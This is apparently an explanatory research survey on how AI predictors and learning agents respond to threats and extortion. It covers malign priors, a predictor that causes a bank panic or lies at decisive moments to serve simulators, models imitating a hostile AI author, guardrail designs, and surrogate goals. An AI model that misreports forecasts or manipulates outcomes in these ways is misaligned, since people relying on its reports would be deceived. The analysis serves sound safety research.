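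But it would also have a reason to cause harm when that made outcomes easier to predict. Suppose a bank's customers panic if the predictor puts the bank's chance of failing above 50%. The bank fails 99% of the time if they panic and 5% of the time if they don't, so either figure is accurate once announced. The predictor's expected loss is 0.20 nats if it announces 5% but only 0.06 if it announces 99%, so it does better by causing the panic. A commenter on Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) warned that the prophecies of pure oracles would be "cynical and self-fulfilling" for a similar reason. Developers can try to stop a predictor from benefiting from the effects of its forecasts, but if they succeed, they also remove its reason to defy simulators.

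A second way is to weight errors by what is at stake. If errors in the real world count a thousand times as much as errors in a simulation, the report with the lowest expected loss is a weighted average:

(5 × 1 + 4 × 1,000 × 0.1) / (5 + 4 × 1,000) ≈ 0.101

The predictor still believes the probability is 0.6 but reports about 0.1, because the score now rewards the answer to a different question. The commenter who disliked pure oracles suggested something similar, an oracle that tries to give accurate answers to its makers in the base universe regardless of how it performs in simulations.

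It's hard to see how ordinary training could teach this. Developers can easily give important questions more weight in the loss, but a question about war looks just as important in a simulation as in the real world. Both versions therefore get the same extra weight, and 0.6 remains the best report. To change that, the weight would have to depend on which world the outcome came from, which nobody inside either world can observe.

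Developers could also change the prior by hand. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* considers an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses. A predictor with this prior would believe 0.1 and report it honestly. Kosoy thinks the prior might be very difficult to build, since it would draw on what she calls metacosmology, the study of what other civilisations might exist and which of them would run simulations. It is also hard to know which programs to exclude, because programs aren't labelled as simulations. And a predictor whose prior gives simulators zero probability can never learn that they exist, however often they intervene. Kosoy adds that knowledge of metacosmology is itself hazardous, and that people who acquire it would need to commit beforehand not to accept blackmail from potential simulators, though that commitment would be theirs and not the predictor's.

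### Imitating people who refuse

A language model can refuse Pascal's mugger without any of these changes. In the first stage of training, it learns to predict text, which includes many examples of people refusing absurd demands. Suppose 95% of the documents in which a stranger threatens somebody with magic powers continue with a refusal. The model minimizes its loss by assigning refusal a probability of 95%, so when it writes the continuation, it will refuse 19 times out of 20. It can do this without estimating whether the threat is credible or whether refusing leads to a better outcome.

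A model that predicts a character's refusal can look just like a system that considers a threatening hypothesis and declines to act on it, until the situation changes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a prompt as an observation from which the model infers what sort of world produced the text. If the prompt describes a frightened clerk whose daughter has been kidnapped, the most likely continuation may well be that he pays. A threatener who can choose the wording can look for a character who gives in, even if the model predicts refusal 95% of the time for other characters.

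Imitation can still deter a threatener who doesn't control the wording. In the threat with payoffs −3 and −10, he gains 3 if the target yields and loses 1 if he has to punish a refusal. Against a model that yields one time in twenty, he loses 0.8 per attempt on average, even though the model's refusals come from its data.

A model that has learned to write refusals can still give a forecast that serves the simulators. It might reply scornfully to the mugger and then, when asked about the President, report 0.6. This can happen because the reply predicts what a person would write, while the forecast predicts what will happen in the world. The people who consulted Matolcsi's oracle wanted forecasts, so its being able to write scornful replies would not have helped them.

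Whether a model imitates refusal also depends on who it predicts is writing. Hubinger and colleagues had an older model, GPT-3.5, continue an article on the future of AI, and it ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer". Its developers had also trained it on human feedback, which may have made that attribution more likely. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an exceptionally strong game of chess would have suggested human grandmasters in 1990, but in 2022 would almost certainly have come from a computer. As AI systems improve, more kinds of impressive text will suggest an AI author, and the model will then respond to threats as it predicts that AI would.

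### When the likeliest author is hostile

Hubinger and colleagues worry most that a predictive model will imitate a hostile AI author. Suppose someone asks a powerful model for a full solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, and specifies a publication date within the next year. People are very unlikely to solve the problem that fast, but a hostile superintelligence could have published a fake solution to manipulate its readers. If the chance that people succeed is one in a million, and the chance that such a superintelligence exists and would publish the text is one in a thousand, the model should assign the hostile author about a thousand times the probability of a human one. It then produces its best imitation of what the hostile author would write.

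A hostile AI author can influence the model's predictions without appearing in its training data, or even existing. Like Matolcsi's simulators, it gains influence by being a probable explanation of the model's input. Log loss rewards the model for reproducing the author's deception as accurately as it can.

Most of the remedies that Hubinger and colleagues consider change what people ask the model. People could ask about a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make AI chips, so that human researchers have years to work without new AI systems. But a superintelligence that already exists could fake evidence of the disaster. If the model assigns a real disaster a lower probability than a faked one, asking about it only raises the probability the model gives to the text having a hostile author. People could instead train a model only on data from the past, when a hidden superintelligence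 was less likely, but the model would be less informed and less useful.

They could also split one improbable request into many modest ones, but if each answer independently has a probability *p* of coming from a hostile author, they can expect one such answer in about every 1/*p*. With *p* at one in 10,000, a project that needs 50,000 answers would get about five from hostile authors. Removing all AI-written text from the training data might teach the model never to predict an AI author, but a superintelligence could get around this by manipulating a person into writing what it wants. Hubinger and colleagues think careful conditioning could produce work somewhat beyond what people do now, but not work that no conceivable human society could produce, since only an AI could plausibly have written that.

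One of their requirements is more relevant to simulators: the predictor must have a fixed, physical idea of its "camera", meaning the whole process that turns events in the world into its data. For a language model, that includes people writing web pages and a company collecting them. A model could learn to predict this particular process, or any stream of data, anywhere, that matches what it has seen so far.

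A stream faked by simulators fits the second idea, but not the first if the model's camera is a specific physical process outside any simulation. So a model with the first idea could report 0.1 for the President's disapproval, because the question would concern only the real President. But both ideas predict the same training data, so log loss can't distinguish between them. Which one a model learns depends on how it generalises, and Hubinger and colleagues say that nobody yet understands this well enough to control it.

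### How many lies a hostile hypothesis can afford

More data might seem to protect better than any choice of questions, since a hypothesis that predicts badly loses weight. One participant in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* cited the limit on total error, which is based on this idea, for a version of the Solomonoff prior that also limits running time.

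A predictor's total loss, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the whole sequence of data. If the predictor averages over many programs and the best one has weight 2^−*K*, where *K* is roughly the program's length, then the predictor gives every sequence at least 2^−*K* times the probability that this program gives it. The predictor's total loss can therefore exceed the program's by at most *K* bits, however long the sequence is.

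Another participant answered that a hostile program can also predict extremely well on average, and so stay within the limit while it waits for the right moment to lie. They offered perhaps $400 for a post showing why the limit rules out such programs.

How much weight a program loses by lying depends on the size of the lie. Suppose a hostile program starts with about a million (2²⁰) times the weight of the best honest one, and makes identical forecasts until a decisive question comes up. If it then gives a probability of 1/1,000 to something that was certain to happen, its advantage falls to about a thousand. A second lie of this size brings the two programs level. But if it gives a probability of 0.6 when the true probability is 0.1, it loses only about 0.8 bits on average, so it can tell about 25 such lies before it uses up its 20-bit advantage.

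The participant also pointed out that the program isn't penalized for false predictions about options that nobody is likely to choose. Suppose the President would approve of surrender with probability 20% and of war with probability 90%. The hostile program correctly reports 20% for surrender and falsely reports 10% for war. The people surrender, the President approves as rarely as the program predicted, and nobody scores its forecast about war. The program stays within the limit on total error, and the aliens get the border planets. To expose the false forecast, the people would occasionally have to go to war against the program's advice, and few governments would do that to check a forecast.

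The critic also argued that the limit on running time probably excludes our universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes so much computing. The predictor must then rely on programs that take shortcuts, and one of these might be a general-purpose reasoner with goals of its own. The defender didn't see this as a problem, because scientists also use approximations and the limit on total error holds whatever the programs are like inside. That limit does hold for programs that only print predictions, but real programs might also try to exploit the hardware they run on. This was acknowledged in the discussion, and the proof doesn't cover it.

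### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called Scientist AI that separates forecasting from acting. Its Predictor estimates the probability that statements are true. Everything that acts is in a scaffold, ordinary code that calls the Predictor and determines what to do with its answers.

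Each record in the training data is labeled as either an established fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or a communication, such as "this person wrote that". A story in which someone defies a mugger is entered as a record that somebody wrote it. The Predictor can use the story to forecast what people do without becoming inclined to do the same. The labeling is meant to keep the Predictor from picking up human drives such as self-preservation, but it would also keep it from learning to refuse threats.

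The training objective is zero only if the Predictor's answer to every question equals the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from its prior and a fixed set of data. Developers must not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, or choose between saved versions based on those effects. If a forecast would affect the event, the Predictor learns to answer questions such as "how likely is the bank to fail if we announce 5%?" without being rewarded for the result. For the bank, both 5% and 99% would be correct if announced, so the scaffold has to choose between them using written criteria that people can inspect.

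Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss, multiplied by how strongly training happens to favour them. For illustration, if the share is one in a trillion and training favours them a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would require a Predictor to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way, but their proof takes this as a premise.

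But "dangerous" here is defined relative to the posterior. If simulators have a large weight in the posterior, a Predictor that reports their influence is doing what its developers trained it to do. Bengio and colleagues want a broad, neutral prior and suggest one that favours short descriptions, the same preference that gives simple universes so much weight in the Solomonoff prior. They expect mechanisms able to carry out a difficult, harmful plan to have little weight in such a prior. This is the earlier disagreement about how probable the simulators are, and the proof doesn't settle it.

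### Where a rule of refusal would go

The design suggests that a rule for refusing threats would have to sit in the scaffold, though this is an inference. The Predictor can't contain the rule, because changing a forecast to defy a threatener would move the forecast away from the posterior. The guardrail, which checks proposed actions for harm, can't contain it either, because it is also a Predictor.

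Without such a rule, the guardrail would give in to some threats. It blocks an action if the action makes harm sufficiently more likely than doing nothing would. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the design as one layer of a larger safety system and gives the example of a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose a criminal has been using the flaw that the patch would close, and he threatens to wipe a hospital's records if anyone installs it. The guardrail estimates an 80% chance that the records will be wiped with the patch and a 1% chance without it. The difference in log-odds is about 6, which exceeds a cautious threshold, so the guardrail blocks the patch and the flaw stays open.

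Now suppose he demands money and will wipe the records unless he gets it by Friday. Doing nothing also leads to an 80% chance of harm, so refusing to pay adds no harm relative to doing nothing, and the guardrail allows it. The guardrail would also let the scaffold pay. The system's resistance to a threat therefore depends on whether the threatener forbids an action or demands one, which has nothing to do with whether refusing is wise.

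A scaffold with a rule of refusal could also ask the Predictor whether the criminal would wipe the records if he knew that nobody would ever give in, which applies the counterfactual test. It could then ask how often people like him threaten systems that refuse, and how often they threaten systems that pay. The answers supply the rates *r* and *s*, which the scaffold can compare with the likely harm and what it would lose by yielding. It would have to ask about refusers and payers in general. If it asked only what would happen after it announced a refusal, the Predictor would hold the threat fixed, since announcing an answer changes only later events in the Predictor's model, and the scaffold would reason as Carl does.

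The design might also help people who receive an unexplained forecast of disaster. A part called the Explainer proposes statements that bear on a question, and the Predictor estimates whether each is true. If a forecast of disapproval rested on the statement "we are in a simulation run by the aliens' sympathisers", people could see this and decide to disregard the forecast. Bengio and colleagues admit that the Predictor may have learned some things that can't be put into words, so the Explainer could miss them.

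### Would training produce an honest oracle?

Nobody has yet shown how to build such a predictor. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for labelling the data but no finished algorithm, and their accuracy results assume that training brings the Predictor ever closer to the posterior.

A commenter raised a similar objection to the oracle in Matolcsi's story, arguing that it is trying to get reward rather than earnestly reporting what it has found, and that systems trained on reward don't behave that way in practice. The commenter said that they instead learn whatever behaviour earned reward, and that devotion to a hypothetical god is a poor strategy during training. Matolcsi agreed that "we won't get such Oracles by training" and described the story as mostly a fun thought experiment with little relevance in the near term.

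The objection has force even if training rewards only accuracy. Training adjusts a predictor based on its loss on actual data, not the loss it expects. If a predictor keeps reporting 0.6 for events that happen 10% of the time, it loses about 0.55 nats more per question than one that reports 0.1. After enough such questions, training would teach it to stop expecting simulators to intervene, just as it would teach it to stop forecasting floods that never came. If simulators did intervene regularly, it would learn to expect that too.

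This kind of training makes a threatening hypothesis less credible on questions that come up often and have answers developers can check. A decision about war with an alien civilisation comes up perhaps once, and the forecast for the rejected option is never scored. The predictor's answer there depends on how it generalises from the other questions, and a predictor with low loss on those could answer either 0.1 or 0.6.

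## What training on the results of actions can teach

Unlike a predictor, which gets no feedback about the option that people reject, a system that acts can refuse a threat and see what follows. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. In a simple version of blackmail, a standard reinforcement learning method produces a payer, even though refusers do better than payers against a blackmailer who predicts them well.

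### Learning to pay

Take the stakes of Mechanical Blackmail, where paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. Suppose the agent pays with probability *y* when it gets a letter. The blackmailer runs a copy of the agent once and writes only if the copy pays, so the letter also comes with probability *y*. (This example is an illustration and not a published result, but it needs only a little calculus.) The agent's average reward per round is

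*J*(*y*) = *y* × [−1,000*y* − 1,000,000(1 − *y*)] = −1,000,000*y* + 999,000*y*²

An agent that never pays gets 0 and one that always pays gets −1,000, so refusing is the best policy.

A policy-gradient method adjusts the agent in the direction estimated to raise its average reward. The standard estimate compares what the agent earned after different actions in the same situation. After a letter, paying earns 999,000 more than refusing, and letters come a fraction *y* of the time, so the estimated slope is 999,000*y*. The slope is positive for any agent that ever pays, so training pushes such an agent towards paying more often.

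The estimate leaves out the extra letters that a more compliant agent attracts. The true slope is

*J*′(*y*) = −1,000,000 + 1,998,000*y*

which is negative when *y* is below about 0.5005 and positive above it.

| Probability of paying | Average reward | Standard estimate of the slope | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −9,900 | 9,990 | −980,020 |
| 40% | −240,160 | 399,600 | −200,800 |
| 60% | −240,360 | 599,400 | 198,800 |
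| 100% | −1,000 | 999,000 | 998,000 |

An agent that starts by paying 1% of the time loses about $9,900 a round. Under the standard method, its losses grow to about $250,000 a round before they shrink to $1,000. Each adjustment makes sense given the letters that have already come, and Carl reasoned the same way when he paid. Even following the true slope teaches the agent to refuse only if it starts out paying less than about half the time; an agent that starts at 60% learns to pay.

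It wouldn't help the agent if the blackmailer predicted each act instead of the general policy. Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, gave basic reinforcement learners a version of Newcomb's problem, and the learners learned to choose the option with the highest expected utility. In the standard problem, the agent doesn't see the prediction before it chooses, so a learner can notice that one choice tends to go with a full box. But the blackmailer's letter reveals his prediction. In rounds with a letter, paying earns −1,000 and refusing earns −1,000,000, however accurate he is, so a learner that tracks these averages pays for the same reason as Eve.

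### Policies that a learner can settle on

The difficulty also arises outside policy gradients. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose rewards depend on their policy as well as their actions. Its first example is a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers can't tell which style it has picked, so they treat the car the same way every day. The results correctly show that careful driving is better on any single day, but they are misleading about a policy of always driving carefully. If a company sells many cars that always drive carefully, people find out and start cutting them off, which makes the cars much slower and removes some of the safety benefit.

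Bell and colleagues consider agents that estimate the value of each action in each situation and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. They use a term from philosophy for the policies such agents can end up with. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available, given that the agent is following that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes one box averages 10 and an agent that always takes both averages 5. But whatever the agent's policy, taking both boxes on a given occasion adds 5, so always taking both is the only strongly ratifiable policy.

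The main theorem covers agents that come to choose their highest-rated action almost all the time, and whose ratings become accurate if their policy settles down. If such an agent settles on a policy, that policy is strongly ratifiable in every situation that keeps coming up. So the agent can't settle on the best policy in this version of Newcomb's problem.

The theorem rules out refusal in the blackmail game for an agent that keeps getting letters. Once a letter has come, paying is better by $999,000 whatever the agent's policy is, so paying is the only ratifiable response. Exploration, or occasionally trying an action at random, keeps the letters coming. If exploration makes a refuser pay 1% of the time when it gets a letter, the blackmailer writes to it in about one round in a hundred, and it pays in about one round in 10,000. If it rates actions by their average past reward, a single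 payment makes it a payer, because it then rates paying at −1,000 and refusing at −1,000,000.

Refusal can survive if the agent stops exploring. For agents that don't keep trying every action, Bell and colleagues prove only that the actions an agent continues to take must be equally good, and a policy that always takes the same action meets that condition automatically. An agent that happens to be refusing when its exploration ends gets no more letters, and so no more evidence against refusing. But it became a refuser by luck, since it never learned from training that refusing was better.

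(Some agents never settle on anything. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts the traveller will choose. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that nearly always picks its top-rated city can't do this, so it can't settle.)

Researchers have found a similar gap in performative reinforcement learning, which also studies policies that change their own environment. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) showed that, under certain assumptions, repeated retraining leads to a stable policy, meaning one that further retraining in the environment it has produced would not change. A stable policy need not be the best one. If blackmail letters arrive at any steady rate, retraining teaches the target to pay, and paying attracts letters. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy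 for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper, notes that earlier work pursued stable policies and asks whether an algorithm can reach the best one.

### Rewards from an overseer

Training might teach something different if the reward came from someone with a better decision theory than the agent's. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that tries to get a high score from an overseer, either a person or a piece of software. The agent uses CDT or EDT to choose the act that will earn the best score, and the overseer uses CDT or EDT to estimate how good that act was. If they use different theories, one of the theories has to determine which act the agent chooses.

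Oesterheld proves that the agent's decision theory determines what the agent does if the overseer sees enough of the outcome that the act itself tells her nothing more about how well things went. If she sees only the act, her own decision theory determines what the agent does.

The termite letter in XOR Blackmail shows the difference, because CDT refuses to pay and EDT pays. Suppose the overseer scores the agent's choice before anyone inspects the house. If she uses EDT, she takes payment as a sign that there are no termites and scores it higher than refusal, so even a CDT agent pays. If she uses CDT, she scores refusal higher, so even an EDT agent refuses. But if she waits for the inspection and scores the agent's total losses, a CDT agent refuses and an EDT agent pays, whichever theory she uses.

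A causal overseer wants the agent to refuse to pay, but when it pays, she believes that the house is probably sound. If her score reflects that belief, she trains the agent to pay. To train it to refuse, she has to leave that belief out of her score.

Both CDT and EDT recommend paying real blackmail once the letter has come, so neither helps train an agent to refuse. An overseer who used UDT could give 0 for refusing and −1,000 for paying, because those are the values of the two policies, and an agent that maximized its score would refuse. Oesterheld's theorem doesn't cover this case, because UDT chooses whole policies. The overseer would also have to score the agent before seeing what refusing cost. If she saw the $1,000,000 loss and scored the agent on it, she would train it to pay. Oesterheld notes that scoring before the outcome is known makes the reward less accurate and may slow learning.

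### Three ways to train a refuser

When an agent has a reputation, refusing one threat can prevent later ones, so the benefit of refusing is an ordinary consequence of the act. Suppose a blackmailer can't predict the agent, but comes back every month until it refuses once. Let a reward next month count for γ times as much as the same reward now. Paying every month costs 1,000/(1 − γ) in total, and refusing costs 1,000,000 once, so refusing is better if γ is above 0.999. In general, γ has to exceed 1 minus the critical risk. For the threat with payoffs −3 and −10, the threshold is 0.7.

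Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to refuse repeated blackmail, provided that the later months belong to the same episode as the refusal. If developers treat each letter as a separate episode, the agent gets no credit for preventing later letters. Learning is also harder if the blackmailer gives up only after three refusals in a row, because an agent that refuses at random 1% of the time will produce such a run in only about one attempt in a million. The agent also learns to refuse only when refusing affects future demands, so it would still pay a blackmailer whom it will meet only once, even if he could predict it well.

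Choosing among whole policies doesn't have that limitation. Developers could run each candidate for a long time among blackmailers who respond to it, and keep the one with the highest total. In the blackmail game, this would favour always refusing. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners assigned values directly to policies and came to use the best policy among those they considered. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It also tests, on small problems of this type, an agent that plans for the worst case.

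But the candidates have to be different enough. A payer that refuses 1% of the time loses about $10,880 a round, because it still gets nearly every letter and occasionally suffers the harm. Developers who consider only small changes to a payer will therefore keep the payer. A candidate does better than the payer only if it pays less than about one time in a thousand.

Training a model on demonstrations requires no blackmail. Developers write examples of an agent refusing threats and train the model to imitate them. Researchers have tried this with language models, as the next section describes. Imitation doesn't use the rewards, so it doesn't matter that paying earns more. But training the same model on results afterwards can undo the refusal. Suppose the model has learned to refuse 99% of the time, and the blackmailer writes to it in 1% of rounds. Each of those rounds pushes it towards paying.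 The change is slow at first, because letters are rare, and then speeds up as the model's payments attract more of them.

### Extorting a learner

Most research on how learners respond to pressure uses a different game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

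In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player who looks only at the previous round can force a fixed relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies, and some of them are extortionate. For every point by which the target's average exceeds 1, the extortioner's exceeds it by χ points:

extortioner's payoff − 1 = χ × (target's payoff − 1)

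*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) used a program with χ = 3. It cooperates 69% of the time after both players have cooperated, and 54% of the time after it has defected against a cooperator. Otherwise it defects. If the target always defects, both players end up with 1 per round. If the target always cooperates, the program cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the target averages 1.91 and the program 3.73. A learner trained only on its own payoff will therefore drift towards full cooperation. Because the learner adapts in this way, extorting it earns the program more than the 3 it could get from a fair partner.

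People gave in to extortion less readily. Hilbe and colleagues had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them what their opponent was. Half faced extortionate programs and half generous ones, which also reward cooperation but never end up ahead of their partner. Against either kind, a player could expect to earn the most by always cooperating. People cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with the generous programs but only 34.2% with the extortionate ones, and a third of those facing extortion never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

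Players who refused the stronger extortioner by cooperating in 10% fewer rounds lost about 1.1 cents a round, while the program lost 2.9 cents. The program was fixed, so nobody could teach it to behave better. However, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones, so anyone choosing a program to play against these people should have chosen a generous one.

Hilbe and colleagues doubt that the students just had too little time to learn what paid best, because the generous programs were equally complicated and offered similar incentives, yet people learned to cooperate with them. More than half the participants also said that a concern for equality had affected their choices. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses data from an experiment of this kind and also casts doubt on the idea that selfish learning fully explains how people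 adapt.

Refusal works less well on an extortioner with other reasons to persist. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, the extortioners were people who could earn a €10 bonus. When their partners punished them by defecting, the extortioners didn't become more cooperative, and the bonus more than made up for what they lost. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, players with more power than their partners earned more if they extorted (27.1 cents) than if they didn't (22.1 cents).

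### Players who don't bend

A player who won't adapt can make an extortioner earn less the more he demands. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call the fixed strategies that do this unbending. One type is a generous strategy that always leaves its user further below the fair payoff of 3 than its partner, for example twice as far. The next table, calculated from their formulas, lists the extortioner's payoff first.

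| χ | Against a target who always cooperates | Against this unbending player |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 2 | 3.5, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.2, 1.4 |
| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 2.05, 1.11 |

The extortioner gains by demanding more from someone who always cooperates, but loses by demanding more from the unbending player. If he adjusts χ to raise his own payoff against the unbending player, he will lower χ towards 1 and split the gains fairly.

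But the unbending player is relying on him to adjust. If he sticks to a χ of 3, she gets 1.4 instead of the 1.91 she could have had. The player who adapts gives way to the one who doesn't, much as in a commitment race. When Chen and Fu let both players learn, they found that even a fast-learning unbending player could enforce fairness, as long as she stayed partly unbending.

Selection among whole strategies can produce such a player without anyone aiming for it. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) used evolutionary and particle-swarm searches to find strategies that did well against more than 170 opponents. These searches score complete strategies and build on the successful ones. Chen and Fu show that PSO Gambler, a strategy found by a particle-swarm search, is unbending under the usual payoffs.

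### Learners that extort each other

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on 100-round games against opponents with many different fixed strategies. The networks learned to work out whom they were facing and adapt during the game. The researchers then froze the weights of one network and trained a new network against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one, because the frozen one still adapted within each game. Language models also adapt to what they read in a conversation, so stopping their training may not protect them from extortion either, though the researchers didn't test language models.

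When the researchers trained two such extortioners against each other, both moved towards cooperation. Networks also learned to cooperate when they faced a mixture of fixed opponents and other learners from the start, but they ended up defecting when they trained only against another learner, or when they were told whom they were playing and so didn't need to work it out. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports a similar pattern among agents that take into account how others learn. A group of only these agents stayed in mutual defection, while a group that also included short-sighted learners reached cooperation. The short-sighted learners were worth extorting, and extortion requires an agent to cooperate some of the time.

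Slow learners can have a similar effect to unbending players. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 players, each following the gradient of its own payoff without looking ahead or seeking a fair result. A player's reciprocity is how much more likely it is to cooperate after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects. If cooperating lowers a player's payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by *b*, the player gains by cooperating more with a partner whose reciprocity is above *c*/*b*. When everyone learned at the same speed, the whole population ended up always defecting. When speeds varied, slow learners kept their high reciprocity long enough for the others to gain by cooperating, and the population settled on a strategy that returns cooperation and forgives some defections.

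### How this differs from a one-off threat

Extortion in this game doesn't fit the definition of a threat very well. An extortioner who knew he could not change his partner's behaviour would defect every round, since defecting earns him 2 more against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. So he has his own reasons for the harm he does, and he influences his partner by adjusting how often he cooperates. A target who yields to the program with χ = 3 gains 0.91 a round if the baseline is mutual defection, which makes the deal a poor offer that she accepts, but she loses 1.09 a round if the baseline is mutual cooperation. Anyone writing a rule for refusing threats would first have to decide which baseline is right.

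The extortioner also doesn't need to predict anyone, because he responds to moves he has already seen. Refusing now therefore affects how he plays later, and a learner can find this out by trying it. But in the blackmail game, refusal helps by preventing letters from being sent, so the agent never sees the benefit and experiences refusing only when it goes badly.

The losses from experimenting also differ. A player who holds out against an unyielding extortioner gives up about half a point a round, and she can change her mind at any time. Someone who refuses the blackmailer loses $1,000,000 at once, and has no later round in which to earn it back if the blackmailer never writes again.

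## Experiments with language models that are threatened

Some threateners will carry out the harm no matter how a developer trains an agent to refuse, and the refusal can then cost $1,000,000. A surrogate goal is meant to reduce that cost. The agent gets an extra goal that its owner has no real stake in, and it treats threats against this goal as seriously as threats against the owner. If threateners target the extra goal, carrying out the threat does no real damage.

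According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) named the idea and compared the extra goal to a honeypot.

### Burning $100

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain surrogate goals with the example of a business owner, Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. Alice tells the agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she has wasted $100 and Bob's business suffers. Now suppose Bob has told his agent to treat Alice burning $100 as exactly as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn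 the money instead. The agent is as likely to give in as before, but if it refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

The threat with payoffs −3 and −10 shows what each side gets.

| What happens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| The agent yields to either threat | −3 | +3 |
| It refuses, and the threatener carries out the ordinary threat | −10 | −1 |
| It refuses, and the threatener carries out the surrogate threat | 0 | −1 |

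Suppose the agent refuses one time in five and the threatener punishes every refusal. The target then loses an average of 4.4 with ordinary threats but only 2.4 with surrogate threats. The threatener gains an average of 2.2 in both cases.

Neither side does worse, however often the agent yields, so this is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how people bargain that is certain to leave everyone at least as well off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) studies such changes for people who bargain through representatives and can't assign probabilities to what the representatives will do. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead, with each country's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war.

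### How a surrogate goal differs from refusal

Unlike a policy of refusal, a surrogate goal isn't meant to deter threats, and Bob may still lose his market. But Alice is no worse off than before, so she has no reason to resist the change or race to commit herself first. Bob also doesn't need to estimate how many threats refusers and payers attract, as he would with a policy of refusal.

This works only if Alice believes that the agent minds the burning as much as the advertisements. Once she has threatened to burn $100, the agent could reason that burning it hurts nobody, and refuse. If she expects this, she will go back to threatening the advertisements. The agent is in a similar position to Fiona with the blackmail letter, except that here it helps to be disposed to yield. An agent that cares only about Bob and follows CDT will ignore the surrogate threat once Alice has made it, so Bob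 has to change what the agent cares about or bind it in some other way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises that others can later detect were broken.

Credibility alone doesn't determine whether Alice makes an ordinary threat or a surrogate one, because both are worth the same to her. To make the surrogate threat more attractive, Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to yield to ordinary threats. If it yields to 80% of surrogate threats and 79% of ordinary ones, the threatener in the table gains 2.2 from a surrogate threat and 2.16 from an ordinary one. But Alice may never notice the surrogate goal, in which case Bob has changed how his agent responds to her ordinary threats without any benefit. Alice and Bob may also not know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other, an obstacle Baumann discusses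 in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*.

Bob might also be tempted to exploit the protection. Since a refusal no longer hurts him, he could have his agent refuse four times out of five. The threatener would then lose 0.2 on average by making surrogate threats, and would have good reason to return to ordinary ones. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, therefore expects the other side to go along with surrogate threats only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. It may therefore matter whether an agent minds the burning before it decides how hard to bargain. If it does, it will bargain as if it had something to lose. An agent that settles its demands first and leaves a successor to deal with surrogate threats has no such restraint.

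According to the agenda, developers could also rule the idea out by accident. A precautionary rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left nobody to ask.

### When each side would agree to it

Someone who benefits from a change might still hold out for a different one. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask when each party would, in its own judgment, choose such a change. In their model, each party submits a computer program that can read the other's program before acting.

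For example, suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Each owner may be confident that the other's program will give way to one that always insists on its owner's preferred slot. Both owners then submit programs that insist, so the assistants don't agree on a meeting.

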